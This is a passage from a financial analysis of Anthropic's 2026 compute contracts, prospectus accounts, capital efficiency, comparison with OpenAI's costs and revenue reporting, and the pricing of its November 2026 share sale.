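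Most of the increase came after Amodei's interview. Anthropic signed a large contract with Google in March, another with Amazon in April, and a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October. In August it agreed to a deal of about $45 billion with Nscale, a smaller cloud company, and by October the two were discussing a second of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a rush to secure capacity after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work.

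The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, on 26 October, left its total commitments blank, so reporters made their own estimates. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put it as high as $750 billion, including chip leases. A week later Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the same week.

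Anthropic will pay this money over almost twenty years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the schedule:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.
- Another $377.7 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year.
- Nearly all of the remaining $447.9 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

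The total also excludes contracts without a fixed price, under which Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion. Most of that is for Google's TPU chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

### The main contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the exit terms and the SpaceX agreements. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the value of the chip leases from Broadcom.

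| Supplier | Amount | Length | Ways out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPU systems) | About $161bn | Five years | Such leases normally run to the end of the term |
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
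| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | The same, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum. If it used only $100 billion of Google's cloud by July 2033, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Spread evenly, the minimums for the three cloud companies come to about $34 billion a year.

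SpaceX's capacity alone costs more than that. The original agreement was for $1.25 billion a month, but Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December 2026. But Anthropic can leave the SpaceX agreements far more easily. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, one agreement would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Anthropic would then pay less than $19 billion from December onward, a small part of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

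But SpaceX can give notice too. It develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and might want the chips for itself. Anthropic could then lose the capacity before it had a replacement.

### Contracts that may never start

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments, or 24%, is conditional or open to cancellation. Some suppliers must first find financing, a building or a permit. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional or cancellable amount falls due by September 2027, so Anthropic has little room to reduce its bill for the coming year.

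Two of Anthropic's smaller suppliers were already in difficulty when it listed. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, wrote on the day trading began that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline for leasing its site. Up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found. Elon Musk had written in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk had an interest in saying this, because his company sells Anthropic compute that Anthropic might otherwise buy from such firms, but the trouble at Lambda and Nscale suggests he was at least partly right.

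These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for data centres that are never built. But it would still lack the compute, and if it has promised customers more capacity, it may have to rent it elsewhere at short notice.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's longer-term approach is Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it. The first site opened in 2026. Fluidstack, Anthropic's partner in the $50 billion building plan of November 2025, is one of the companies that develop and operate the sites.

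The main advantage is that Anthropic can secure the building and the power early, because these take longest, and choose the chips later, when its needs are "more certain". At $50 billion a gigawatt, it can commit roughly $10 billion at first and wait to spend the other $40 billion, on equipment, until it knows more about demand. If it has overestimated demand, it will have an empty building but won't have spent the $40 billion on idle chips.

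This fits Amodei's February argument well, since he doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. But Anthropic has put off less than the description implies. It has already signed about $161 billion of chip leases with Broadcom, more than it owes any cloud company.

Power is the least flexible of Anthropic's computing commitments. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the power and data centre arrangements last 20 years, with prices that rise every year. Under them, Anthropic must pay for compute even if it doesn't use it, and must cover the full cost of fuel, without a cap. Some planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity. A 20-year power contract lasts four times as long as a five-year chip lease, and it is hard to predict what an AI company will need in 2045.

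Anthropic expects this capacity to be cheaper than what it rents now and intends to use it to replace short-term compute. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that much of the $895.4 billion relates to Anthropic Direct.

### The short-term compute of the third quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, 77% more than in the second. About half of this, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute. Revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, so this spending grew from 48% of revenue to 58%. Anthropic named it as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

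Anthropic needed the extra compute because its long-term contracts had not kept up with demand. It admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past, and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. It typically has to order compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so most of the capacity it had under long-term contracts in the summer of 2026 came from decisions made in 2025.

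Anthropic doesn't name the supplier of the short-term compute, but most of it probably came from SpaceX. SpaceX's accounts for the same quarter show that one unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion, over a third of its revenue. Bloomberg reported in October that this customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two sums closely match but doesn't treat them as the same money.

Short-term compute tends to cost more because the supplier takes more of the risk. A cloud company with a seven-year contract can borrow cheaply against it and be sure of recovering the cost of its chips. If the customer can leave in 90 days, the company might be left with idle machines that quickly lose value, so it charges more. A buyer who needs capacity within weeks also has little bargaining power.

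Anthropic says only that this compute costs "significantly more" than its long-term equivalent. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, about $1.7 billion less than Anthropic paid in the quarter. Its total bill would then have been $8.2 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. That is the same as in the second quarter, so a premium of that size would explain the whole increase since then.

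### Whether earlier caution was a mistake

The premium results at least partly from Anthropic's earlier caution. In February Amodei said he accepted some risk that demand would exceed what Anthropic could serve, and by the summer it had.

But Anthropic would have needed remarkable confidence to buy the capacity in time. In July 2025, about when it would have had to place the order, its annualized revenue was $4 billion. At long-term prices, and still assuming a 50% premium, the extra compute would have cost about $13 billion a year, more than three times that revenue. A five-year contract would have cost about $67 billion, which could have ruined the company if growth had stalled. An extra $1.7 billion in a quarter with $17 billion of revenue looks like a reasonable price for avoiding that risk.

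The surcharge understates the full cost because Anthropic also disappointed customers. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits come from the customer's plan rather than a shortage of chips, but the gap is large. An October post by Parekh estimates that bringing new data centres into service a month earlier is worth $1.3 billion. On that estimate, a few months' delay could cost Anthropic more than the premium it paid in the third quarter.

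Anthropic could also have served more customers by moving machines away from research, as in Amodei's model. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while the total compute bill was $8.9 billion. The figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but they suggest that most of Anthropic's compute went to research and other uses. Part of the third-quarter premium therefore probably paid for continuing research while demand rose, which was a choice about future models as much as a forecasting error.

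### Why the ratio to revenue barely moved

Anthropic's annualised revenue, calculated as four times its third-quarter revenue, was $67.8 billion. Its commitments of $895.4 billion were about 13 times that amount, compared with 10 to 12.5 times in the January press figures.

The prospectus allows a closer comparison, using annualised revenue of $8.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

| Commitments counted | Amount | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
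|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $104.8bn | $8.2bn | 12.8 |
| November 2026 | $895.4bn | $67.8bn | 13.2 |
| November 2026, without conditional or cancellable contracts | $681.6bn | $67.8bn | 10.0 |
| November 2026, with the contracts that have no fixed price | $1,045bn to $1,070bn | $67.8bn | 15.4 to 15.8 |

Anthropic's total computing commitments grew about ninefold, but their ratio to revenue barely changed because revenue grew more than eightfold. By this measure, Anthropic was betting about as heavily on its own growth in November as it had been at the time of Daniela Amodei's interview. A defender of the company could fairly say that it had applied the same caution to a much larger business.

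The ratio has stayed near 13 because Anthropic has signed new contracts almost as fast as its sales have grown. If revenue grew by 47% a quarter for another year and Anthropic made no further commitments, the ratio would fall to about 3. The stable ratio is less reassuring than it looks because Anthropic's largest commitments are always based on its most recent, and highest, revenue. If growth stops, the company will have just signed contracts that assumed growth would continue.

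### What happens if growth stops

Kahn reports that at the end of June 2026 Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than 2% of what Anthropic had then committed to spend. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap.

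The next 12 months are a useful test because most of the $69.8 billion due in that period is firm. Cape Fear Advisors gives two scenarios for revenue. In one, growth stays at the third quarter's pace. In the other, the growth rate keeps falling by about two thirds every quarter, as it did between the second quarter and the third, and revenue is $81.7 billion. The first row of the table adds a scenario with no growth for a year.

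| Path for revenue | Revenue over 12 months | Contracted bill per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | $67.8bn | $1.03 |
| Growth keeps slowing sharply | $81.7bn | $0.85 |
| Growth stays at 47% a quarter | $193.6bn | $0.36 |

The middle path would leave only 15 cents of each dollar for staff, marketing and everything else, so Anthropic would almost certainly lose money. It could afford this for a while. Excluding any money from the share sale, Sean counts $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit, which together are about twice the year's bill.

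The contracts are riskier for Anthropic in the later years, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion, Anthropic would fall short by about $48 billion a year before paying salaries. Ending the SpaceX agreements and some of the conditional contracts would help, but most of the money would still be due. To keep compute at half of revenue, Anthropic would need about $232 billion of revenue a year, more than three times its current level.

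Anthropic would pass Amodei's February test, but not by a wide margin. Its bill for the coming year is close to its current revenue, and it has not bet on tenfold growth. A company following his trillion-dollar example would owe a hundred times its starting revenue within two years. But Anthropic now needs to grow, as it acknowledges in the prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline.

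### Suppliers that are also investors

Several of the companies that sell Anthropic compute also invest in it. Its deals are therefore open to the same criticism as OpenAI's, that suppliers are funding purchases of their own products.

Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic around the time they signed their large contracts with it. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares, and the following month Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion. Both offered further financing, and Broadcom offered financing for the rent on the equipment it leases to Anthropic.

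| Supplier | Shares bought under the 2026 agreements | Further financing available | Total as a share of its contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn | Up to $20bn | 25% |
| Amazon | $5bn | Up to $15bn | 18% |
| Broadcom | None | Up to $42bn | 26% |

Amazon's extra money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach milestones for compute capacity, which ties the investment to the sales. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, it can choose to collect by reducing certain payments it owes Anthropic instead of in cash. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are also customers and competitors of Anthropic.

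Other lenders also depend on the suppliers' support. In June, Augment Pulse described a planned debt deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, whose chip sales the loan would fund, would protect the senior lenders if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that it doesn't need the suppliers' money to pay its current bills. Mowshowitz notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so customers were covering its running costs. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in that half-year, of which only $15 billion, or about 14%, came from Google and Amazon. By the end of June it had drawn none of Google's additional $20 billion. The agreements also limit the suppliers' influence by capping Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although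 each company can waive its own cap.

That is a good answer to the claim that suppliers were simply funding Anthropic's purchases in 2026, but it is less convincing for the years ahead. Two years of bills at the rate expected from late 2027 would exceed all the cash, investments and credit that Anthropic held in September, so the company may come to need the financing it has not yet used. Some of that financing might not be available, because Google can hold back part of its $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Anthropic would be most likely to miss them when it was struggling to pay for its compute. Google would then be losing business from Anthropic while its Anthropic shares fell in value.

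## What Anthropic's prospectus shows about its efficiency

Anthropic's S-1, published in October 2026, contains audited accounts for 2025 and unaudited accounts for the first half of 2026. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The accounts confirm that Anthropic has used up very little of its investors' money. They also show that it was still spending far more on compute than it earned when Daniela Amodei made her efficiency claim, and that the improvement since then came mainly from very fast sales growth.

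### Seven quarters of results

Rijo gives the exact revenue and operating results from the filings. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports how quickly compute costs rose during 2026, so earlier costs can be worked out from the third-quarter bill of $9.86 billion. Compute cost in the table includes research and training as well as inference.

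| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin | Compute cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | Loss in both quarters | – | About 200% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38bn | Loss | – | 148% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.04bn | Loss | – | 145% to 149% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73bn | –$1,667m | About –12% | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56bn | $974m | 19% | 48% |
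| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | –$567m | 15% | 58% |

The shares for 2025 are less certain than those for 2026. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which reports that compute spending rose 382% over the following year. The fourth quarter is shown as a range because Tully gives two slightly different figures for it. The first-half figure is what remains of the $7.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025 after subtracting the third and fourth quarters.

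In the last quarter of 2025, just before the CNBC interview, Anthropic spent nearly $1.50 on compute alone for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending 58 cents. Its compute spending that quarter was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, but its revenue was 12.3 times as high.

The second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable one of the seven. Operating profit beat the forecast investors had seen in May by more than $400 million. In that quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% and its compute costs by 64%. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its aircraft well in advance. The lease costs the same whether the seats are full or empty, so profits jump when demand is unexpectedly strong.

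Anthropic's compute spending was 48% of revenue in the second quarter, partly because it had bought too little compute and had no spare capacity to sell. It fixed the shortage in the summer by renting short-term compute at a higher price, and compute spending rose again as a share of revenue. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 48% as the company's normal level.

### Why the third quarter showed a loss

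Besides short-term compute, Anthropic blamed the operating loss on a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. It makes the matching donations in its own shares, so the charge used no cash. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Its second-quarter margin was the same, although that quarter may have included smaller charges of the same kind.

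The margins were similar because two changes cancelled out. Compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, while other operating costs, excluding the $2.0 billion, fell from about 43% to 33%. Anthropic got more revenue for each dollar it spent on staff, marketing and offices, but less for each dollar it spent on compute.

Lower prices explain a little of the rise in compute's share of revenue. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, compute would have been 56% of revenue instead of 58%.

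Anthropic's adjusted operating margin excludes stock-based compensation and the donation charges. On that basis, the company made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, up from about $2.2 billion in the second, even though the margin shrank. The gap between the adjusted profit and the reported loss is about $3.1 billion. The donation program accounts for $2.0 billion of that, and most or all of the remaining $1.1 billion or so is stock-based compensation.

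It is reasonable to leave out the donation charge when judging how well the business runs, because Anthropic could end the donation program without losing customers. There is less reason to leave out pay in shares, because engineers who didn't receive shares would want more cash, and the shares they receive dilute other shareholders' stakes. If pay in shares counts as a cost and the donations don't, the third-quarter margin is about 8%, which is probably the fairest of the three figures.

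### How a $104 billion loss can cost almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all of the loss comes from an accounting rule about convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, usually when the company raises more money or lists. Suppose a company worth $50 billion borrows $1 billion from an investor and promises to repay it with 2% of its shares, which are then worth $1 billion. A year later the company is worth $150 billion, so 2% of its shares is worth $3 billion. The company now owes the investor $2 billion more, and under the accounting rules it must report that increase as a loss.

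Alder will never pay that $2 billion in cash, because it will settle the debt in shares. If its value then fell to $100 billion, it would report a gain of $1 billion. Rises in Alder's value will keep lowering its reported net result until the notes convert into shares and the revaluations stop.

Alder's existing shareholders still gave up a stake now worth $3 billion for $1 billion. But they would be in the same position if Alder had sold ordinary shares for $1 billion at the start, and its accounts would then have shown no loss. The charge reflects how much a company's shares have risen in value since it raised the money, and doesn't measure how efficiently the company runs.

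The figures in Strauss and O'Reilly's account of the filing break Anthropic's loss down as follows.

| First nine months of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | –$1.3bn |
| Interest earned on cash and investments | $2.4bn |
| Convertible notes and similar contracts | –$94.3bn |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | About –$10.8bn |
| **Net loss** | **–$104.0bn** |

The losses were largest in the first half of the year, when Anthropic's valuation more than doubled. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts the net loss for those six months at $80.7 billion. The third quarter added $23.3 billion. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025. Dina reports a net loss of $42 billion for that year, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The other $8 billion or so was a more ordinary loss, but still large for a company with $4.6 billion of revenue.

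Anthropic started 2026 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments and raised $110.8 billion in the first half, for a total of $131.1 billion. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion. Unless it also raised a large sum in the third quarter, its other receipts almost exactly matched its payments over the nine months, although it reported a loss of $104 billion for that period.

### Cash raised and cash held

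Mowshowitz made the most striking claim about the prospectus, that "Anthropic has spent very little money", because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The second figure agrees with the September balance. The difference between the two is

$141 billion raised − $131 billion held = $10 billion

and this is a good estimate of Anthropic's cash burn over its whole life. Any money that came in from investors and is no longer there must have gone on costs that customers' payments didn't cover.

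Measured by cash burn, Anthropic's claim to be capital-efficient is true by a wide margin. Ten billion dollars is a small sum for building one of the two or three leading AI companies. OpenAI's forecasts in early 2026 implied that it would burn more than twice that in an average year.

Anthropic's operating expenses were $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch, and more than half of that went to compute and infrastructure. By 2026, revenue from customers covered nearly all of its spending.

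The comparison with $141 billion also makes the company look better than it should, because it raised $110.8 billion of that in the first half of 2026. That leaves about $30 billion raised by the end of 2025, when it held $20.3 billion.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from investors since 2021 | About $30bn | About $141bn |
| Still held | $20bn | $131bn |
| Used | $10bn | $10bn |
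| Used, as a share of money raised | 33% | 7% |

The share of investors' money that Anthropic had used fell from a third at the end of 2025 to 7% nine months later because new funding rounds increased the total raised. The amount used barely changed. A large round lowers this percentage for any company, so the $10 billion used is more informative than the 7%. The table also suggests that Anthropic had more or less stopped burning cash by 2026, which is better evidence of efficiency than Mowshowitz's ratio.

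A cash balance on one date can also mislead. Tully reports that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so the total rose by about $10 billion during a quarter with an operating loss. Customers may have paid early, suppliers may have billed late, or some of the investors' money may have arrived after June.

Mowshowitz also writes that "Anthropic is profitable", citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, or about $3.45 billion after capital spending. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months, so its cash flow before capital spending was about $4.6 billion higher than its operating result. About half of that difference is the costs that the adjusted figures leave out, mainly pay in shares. The rest comes from items such as the timing of payments and the interest on its cash.

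Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest over nine months, almost twice its operating loss. The interest came from tens of billions of dollars of investors' money that Anthropic didn't yet need, so it doesn't show whether selling Claude is profitable. Without the interest, Anthropic's lifetime cash burn would be above $12 billion.

The $10 billion also leaves out almost all of the $895.4 billion of commitments, and the chips and buildings that Anthropic's suppliers paid for.

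### The "compute efficiency" gain of more than four times

On the website for its IPO, Anthropic lists among the highlights of the third quarter a compute efficiency gain of more than four times. A reader could easily take this to mean that Claude now needs less than a quarter of the computing it once did. Tully explains that the company uses the term for something else:

compute efficiency = revenue ÷ cost of compute and infrastructure

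Compute efficiency is revenue divided by compute costs, the inverse of the ratio in the last column of the quarterly table. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion gave a compute efficiency of 2.08. In the third quarter it fell to 1.72.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. From the third quarter of 2025, when the ratio was about 0.68, it rose only about two and a half times to reach 1.72. To have more than quadrupled, it must have started below 0.43. It averaged about 0.5 in the first half of 2025 and was probably lower at the start of that half than at the end, so the first quarter of 2025 is the most likely base. The highlight appears next to one-year growth figures for revenue and large customers, but the gain in compute efficiency seems to have taken a year and a half.

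The ratio should matter to investors because compute is Anthropic's biggest cost, and a company whose revenue stays below its compute bill can't survive without new funding. The rise from about 0.5 to 1.72 is the main reason Anthropic stopped burning cash.

It can't show whether Anthropic has become better at using chips, because it combines the effects of technology, prices and the balance between research and sales. Most of the compute bill goes on research and training (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), and that part doesn't rise automatically when customers use Claude more.

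Suppose Alder spends $2 billion a quarter on research compute, and 20 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At $2 billion of revenue, its compute bill is $2.4 billion and its compute efficiency is 0.83. At $10 billion of revenue, the bill is $4 billion and the ratio is 2.5. Alder's compute efficiency has tripled because it spread the same research spending over more sales, while its chips, its models and its cost of answering a question stayed the same.

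The ratio can also fail to reflect a technical gain. If Alder's engineers halve the cost of answering each question, and competition forces Alder to halve its prices, its revenue and its inference bill both fall by half. Its inference cost per dollar of revenue doesn't change, but its research bill stays the same, so its compute efficiency gets worse. This may already be happening to Anthropic on a small scale, given the $600 million of price cuts and discounts.

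Before the S-1, PitchBook probably underestimated Anthropic's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) when it put the figure at about 44% for the second quarter. It seems to have treated all compute as a cost of serving customers, including the large share used for research, since 44% is what remains after subtracting the 56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue in the forecast investors saw in May. Inference cost $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half, or only about 15 cents per dollar. Other costs of serving customers, such as cloud partners' cut, would lower the margin, but it was probably still well above 44%.

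A more useful figure would be the cost of processing each token, the unit by which Anthropic bills most of its usage. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the company reports neither how many tokens it processes for customers nor its revenue and cost per token. They want AI companies to disclose such figures, noting that the SEC already makes oil and gas producers report their output and their average price and cost per barrel. They run a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, so they were likely to find gaps, but this one is important because cost per token would help an outsider separate better engineering from higher sales. However, a token from a large model costs more to process than one from a small model, so a shift between models would look like a change in efficiency.

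The measure will also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment as well, including the chip systems from Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an oil company investing in a well and spreading the cost over time. If Anthropic accounts for the leases as purchases made with borrowed money, part of each payment will count as interest, which is not an operating cost. The Broadcom leases average about $32 billion a year. If a tenth of that were interest, operating costs would be more than $3 billion a year lower, and the operating margin would improve without Anthropic saving any money. Its operating cash flow would also look better, because repayments of the borrowed sum count as financing.

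### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI has not published accounts, but the press has reported its third-quarter results. It took in $10 billion of revenue, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That quarterly loss is slightly larger than all the cash Anthropic has burned since 2021, although operating loss and cash burn are not quite the same measure.

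A company's costs are its revenue plus its operating loss, so OpenAI's adjusted costs were $20.9 billion. Anthropic had a 15% adjusted margin on revenue of $17.0 billion, so its adjusted costs were $14.4 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, adjusted | $17.0bn | $14.4bn | $0.85 |
| Anthropic, all operating costs | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | $1.03 |
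| OpenAI, adjusted | $10.0bn | $20.9bn | $2.09 |

In a disappointing quarter for Anthropic, the company had 70% more revenue than OpenAI and about 30% lower adjusted costs. This is the clearest evidence for "more with less" in the figures released since January.

The two adjusted figures may leave out different things. Anthropic's excludes pay in shares and donations but includes the full cost of training its models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its figure in the same way until it publishes a prospectus. But OpenAI spent more per dollar of revenue whatever its figure excludes. If the figure leaves out nothing, the fair comparison is with Anthropic's full operating costs, and OpenAI still spent twice as much. If it leaves out pay in shares, as Anthropic's does, or part of its training costs, the real gap is wider.

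A more serious problem with the comparison is that it ignores what the money was for. Much of OpenAI's spending goes on free users and research, either of which could bring in revenue later. Dividing one quarter's costs by the same quarter's revenue counts all such spending as waste. Anthropic would have looked wasteful by this measure in the second half of 2025, when compute alone cost it nearly $1.50 per dollar of revenue, but its sales caught up within nine months. OpenAI may be in a similar position now, so its costs of $2.09 per dollar of revenue don't prove that it spends badly. A sudden jump in sales on that scale seems less likely for OpenAI, though, because it had a bigger business than Anthropic a year ago and has grown more slowly since.

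### Sales through cloud partners

Anthropic and OpenAI may also count revenue differently, as Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautioned in August when it put OpenAI's run rate at $40 billion. The disagreement is over how to count sales that Amazon, Google and Microsoft make on a lab's behalf. If a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can report $100 in revenue and a $20 cost (gross reporting) or $80 in revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way.

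US accounting rules determine which method a company must use. It reports the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it acts more like an agent or a supplier to the seller. Two labs with different contracts can therefore correctly report similar sales in different ways.

The choice matters a great deal for Anthropic because more than 40% of its revenue comes through the three cloud companies' marketplaces. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (June 2026) predicted that the gap between Anthropic's run rate and the net revenue in its accounts could become the most discussed line in the S-1.

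Anthropic's run rate turned out to be very close to the revenue in its accounts. The run rate was $47 billion in May, in the middle of the second quarter, and revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $46.2 billion. If the accounts had used a much stricter method, the second figure would have been far lower, so Anthropic evidently counts partner sales in much the same way in both.

The $8 billion overstatement that OpenAI's Denise Dresser alleged in April also looks too high if it refers only to the partners' cut. If 40% of the $30 billion run rate at that time came through partners, they were selling Claude at a rate of $12 billion a year. They would have to keep two thirds of that, an extraordinary commission, for the overstatement to reach $8 billion. But Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each partner or how much it earns through each, so outsiders can't tell whether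 the figure is right. Strauss and O'Reilly argue that existing SEC rules could require much of this information.

Several outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the figure was about $50 billion, and that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's revenue would therefore be about 40% higher under Anthropic's method.

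Applying the same 40% to the third quarter adds $4 billion to OpenAI's revenue. It also adds $4 billion to its costs, because the partners keep that money:

($20.9 billion + $4 billion) ÷ ($10 billion + $4 billion) = $1.78

Converting Anthropic to OpenAI's method is harder because the partners' cut is unknown. If they keep 20% of the sales they handle, which make up 40% of the total, Anthropic's revenue and costs would both fall by about $1.4 billion, and its adjusted cost per dollar of revenue would go from 85 cents to 84. Neither conversion brings the two companies' costs per dollar close together. Under either method, Anthropic made an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter, and OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion.

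The size of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI depends on how partner sales are counted. By Anthropic's own figures, its third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's, but the lead shrinks to about 21% if partner sales are counted in full for both companies. Counting these sales in full, known as gross reporting, also raises Anthropic's measured compute efficiency because it includes the partners' cut in revenue but not in the cost of compute.

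### Revenue per dollar raised

In January, OpenAI led Anthropic on revenue per dollar raised, with 22 cents of 2025 revenue to Anthropic's 11 cents. Anthropic has since moved ahead. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $67.8 billion, or 48 cents for each of the $141 billion it had raised. A few months earlier, PitchBook had calculated 37 cents, based on a run rate of $47 billion and $126.8 billion raised.

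OpenAI's total funding stood at over $180 billion after its March round, so its $40 billion of annualized revenue comes to 22 cents per dollar raised. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion raises the figure to 27 cents. Also counting partner sales in full raises it to 38 cents, which is about the best case for OpenAI and still well below Anthropic's 48 cents.

Both companies raised more than $100 billion in 2026, but Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its funding.

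According to MarketWatch, Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients in late October that Anthropic had "demonstrated efficient use of capital". But he said that taking more direct control of its computing would test this in the coming quarters. Anthropic's chip leases from Broadcom alone exceed all the money it has raised from investors.

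## The share sale of November 2026

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and received the money from its IPO on 20 November. The valuation under discussion fell by about half in the weeks before the sale, but Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price than it had asked for.

### From the public filing to the price

Anthropic (2026) published its S-1 on 26 October, before it had set a price range or a number of shares. It began the roadshow on 10 November, the earliest date the 15-day rule allowed.

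The price was still in dispute. Parekh recounts that people were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion around the end of September. Later $1.5 trillion became the high end, and after technology shares fell sharply following the US midterm elections, major investors pushed for something closer to $1 trillion. Late on 9 November, banks received a copy of the filing with a top price of $80. Within hours, Anthropic said the pricing details in that copy were inaccurate but did not explain what was wrong. The terms it announced the next morning were slightly more modest (Anthropic, 2026).

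| | Copy sent to banks, 9 November | Roadshow terms, 10 November | Final terms, 18 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 866.7m | 825m | 980m |
| Price | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 | $83 |
| Most the sale could raise | $69.3bn | $64.4bn | $81.3bn |
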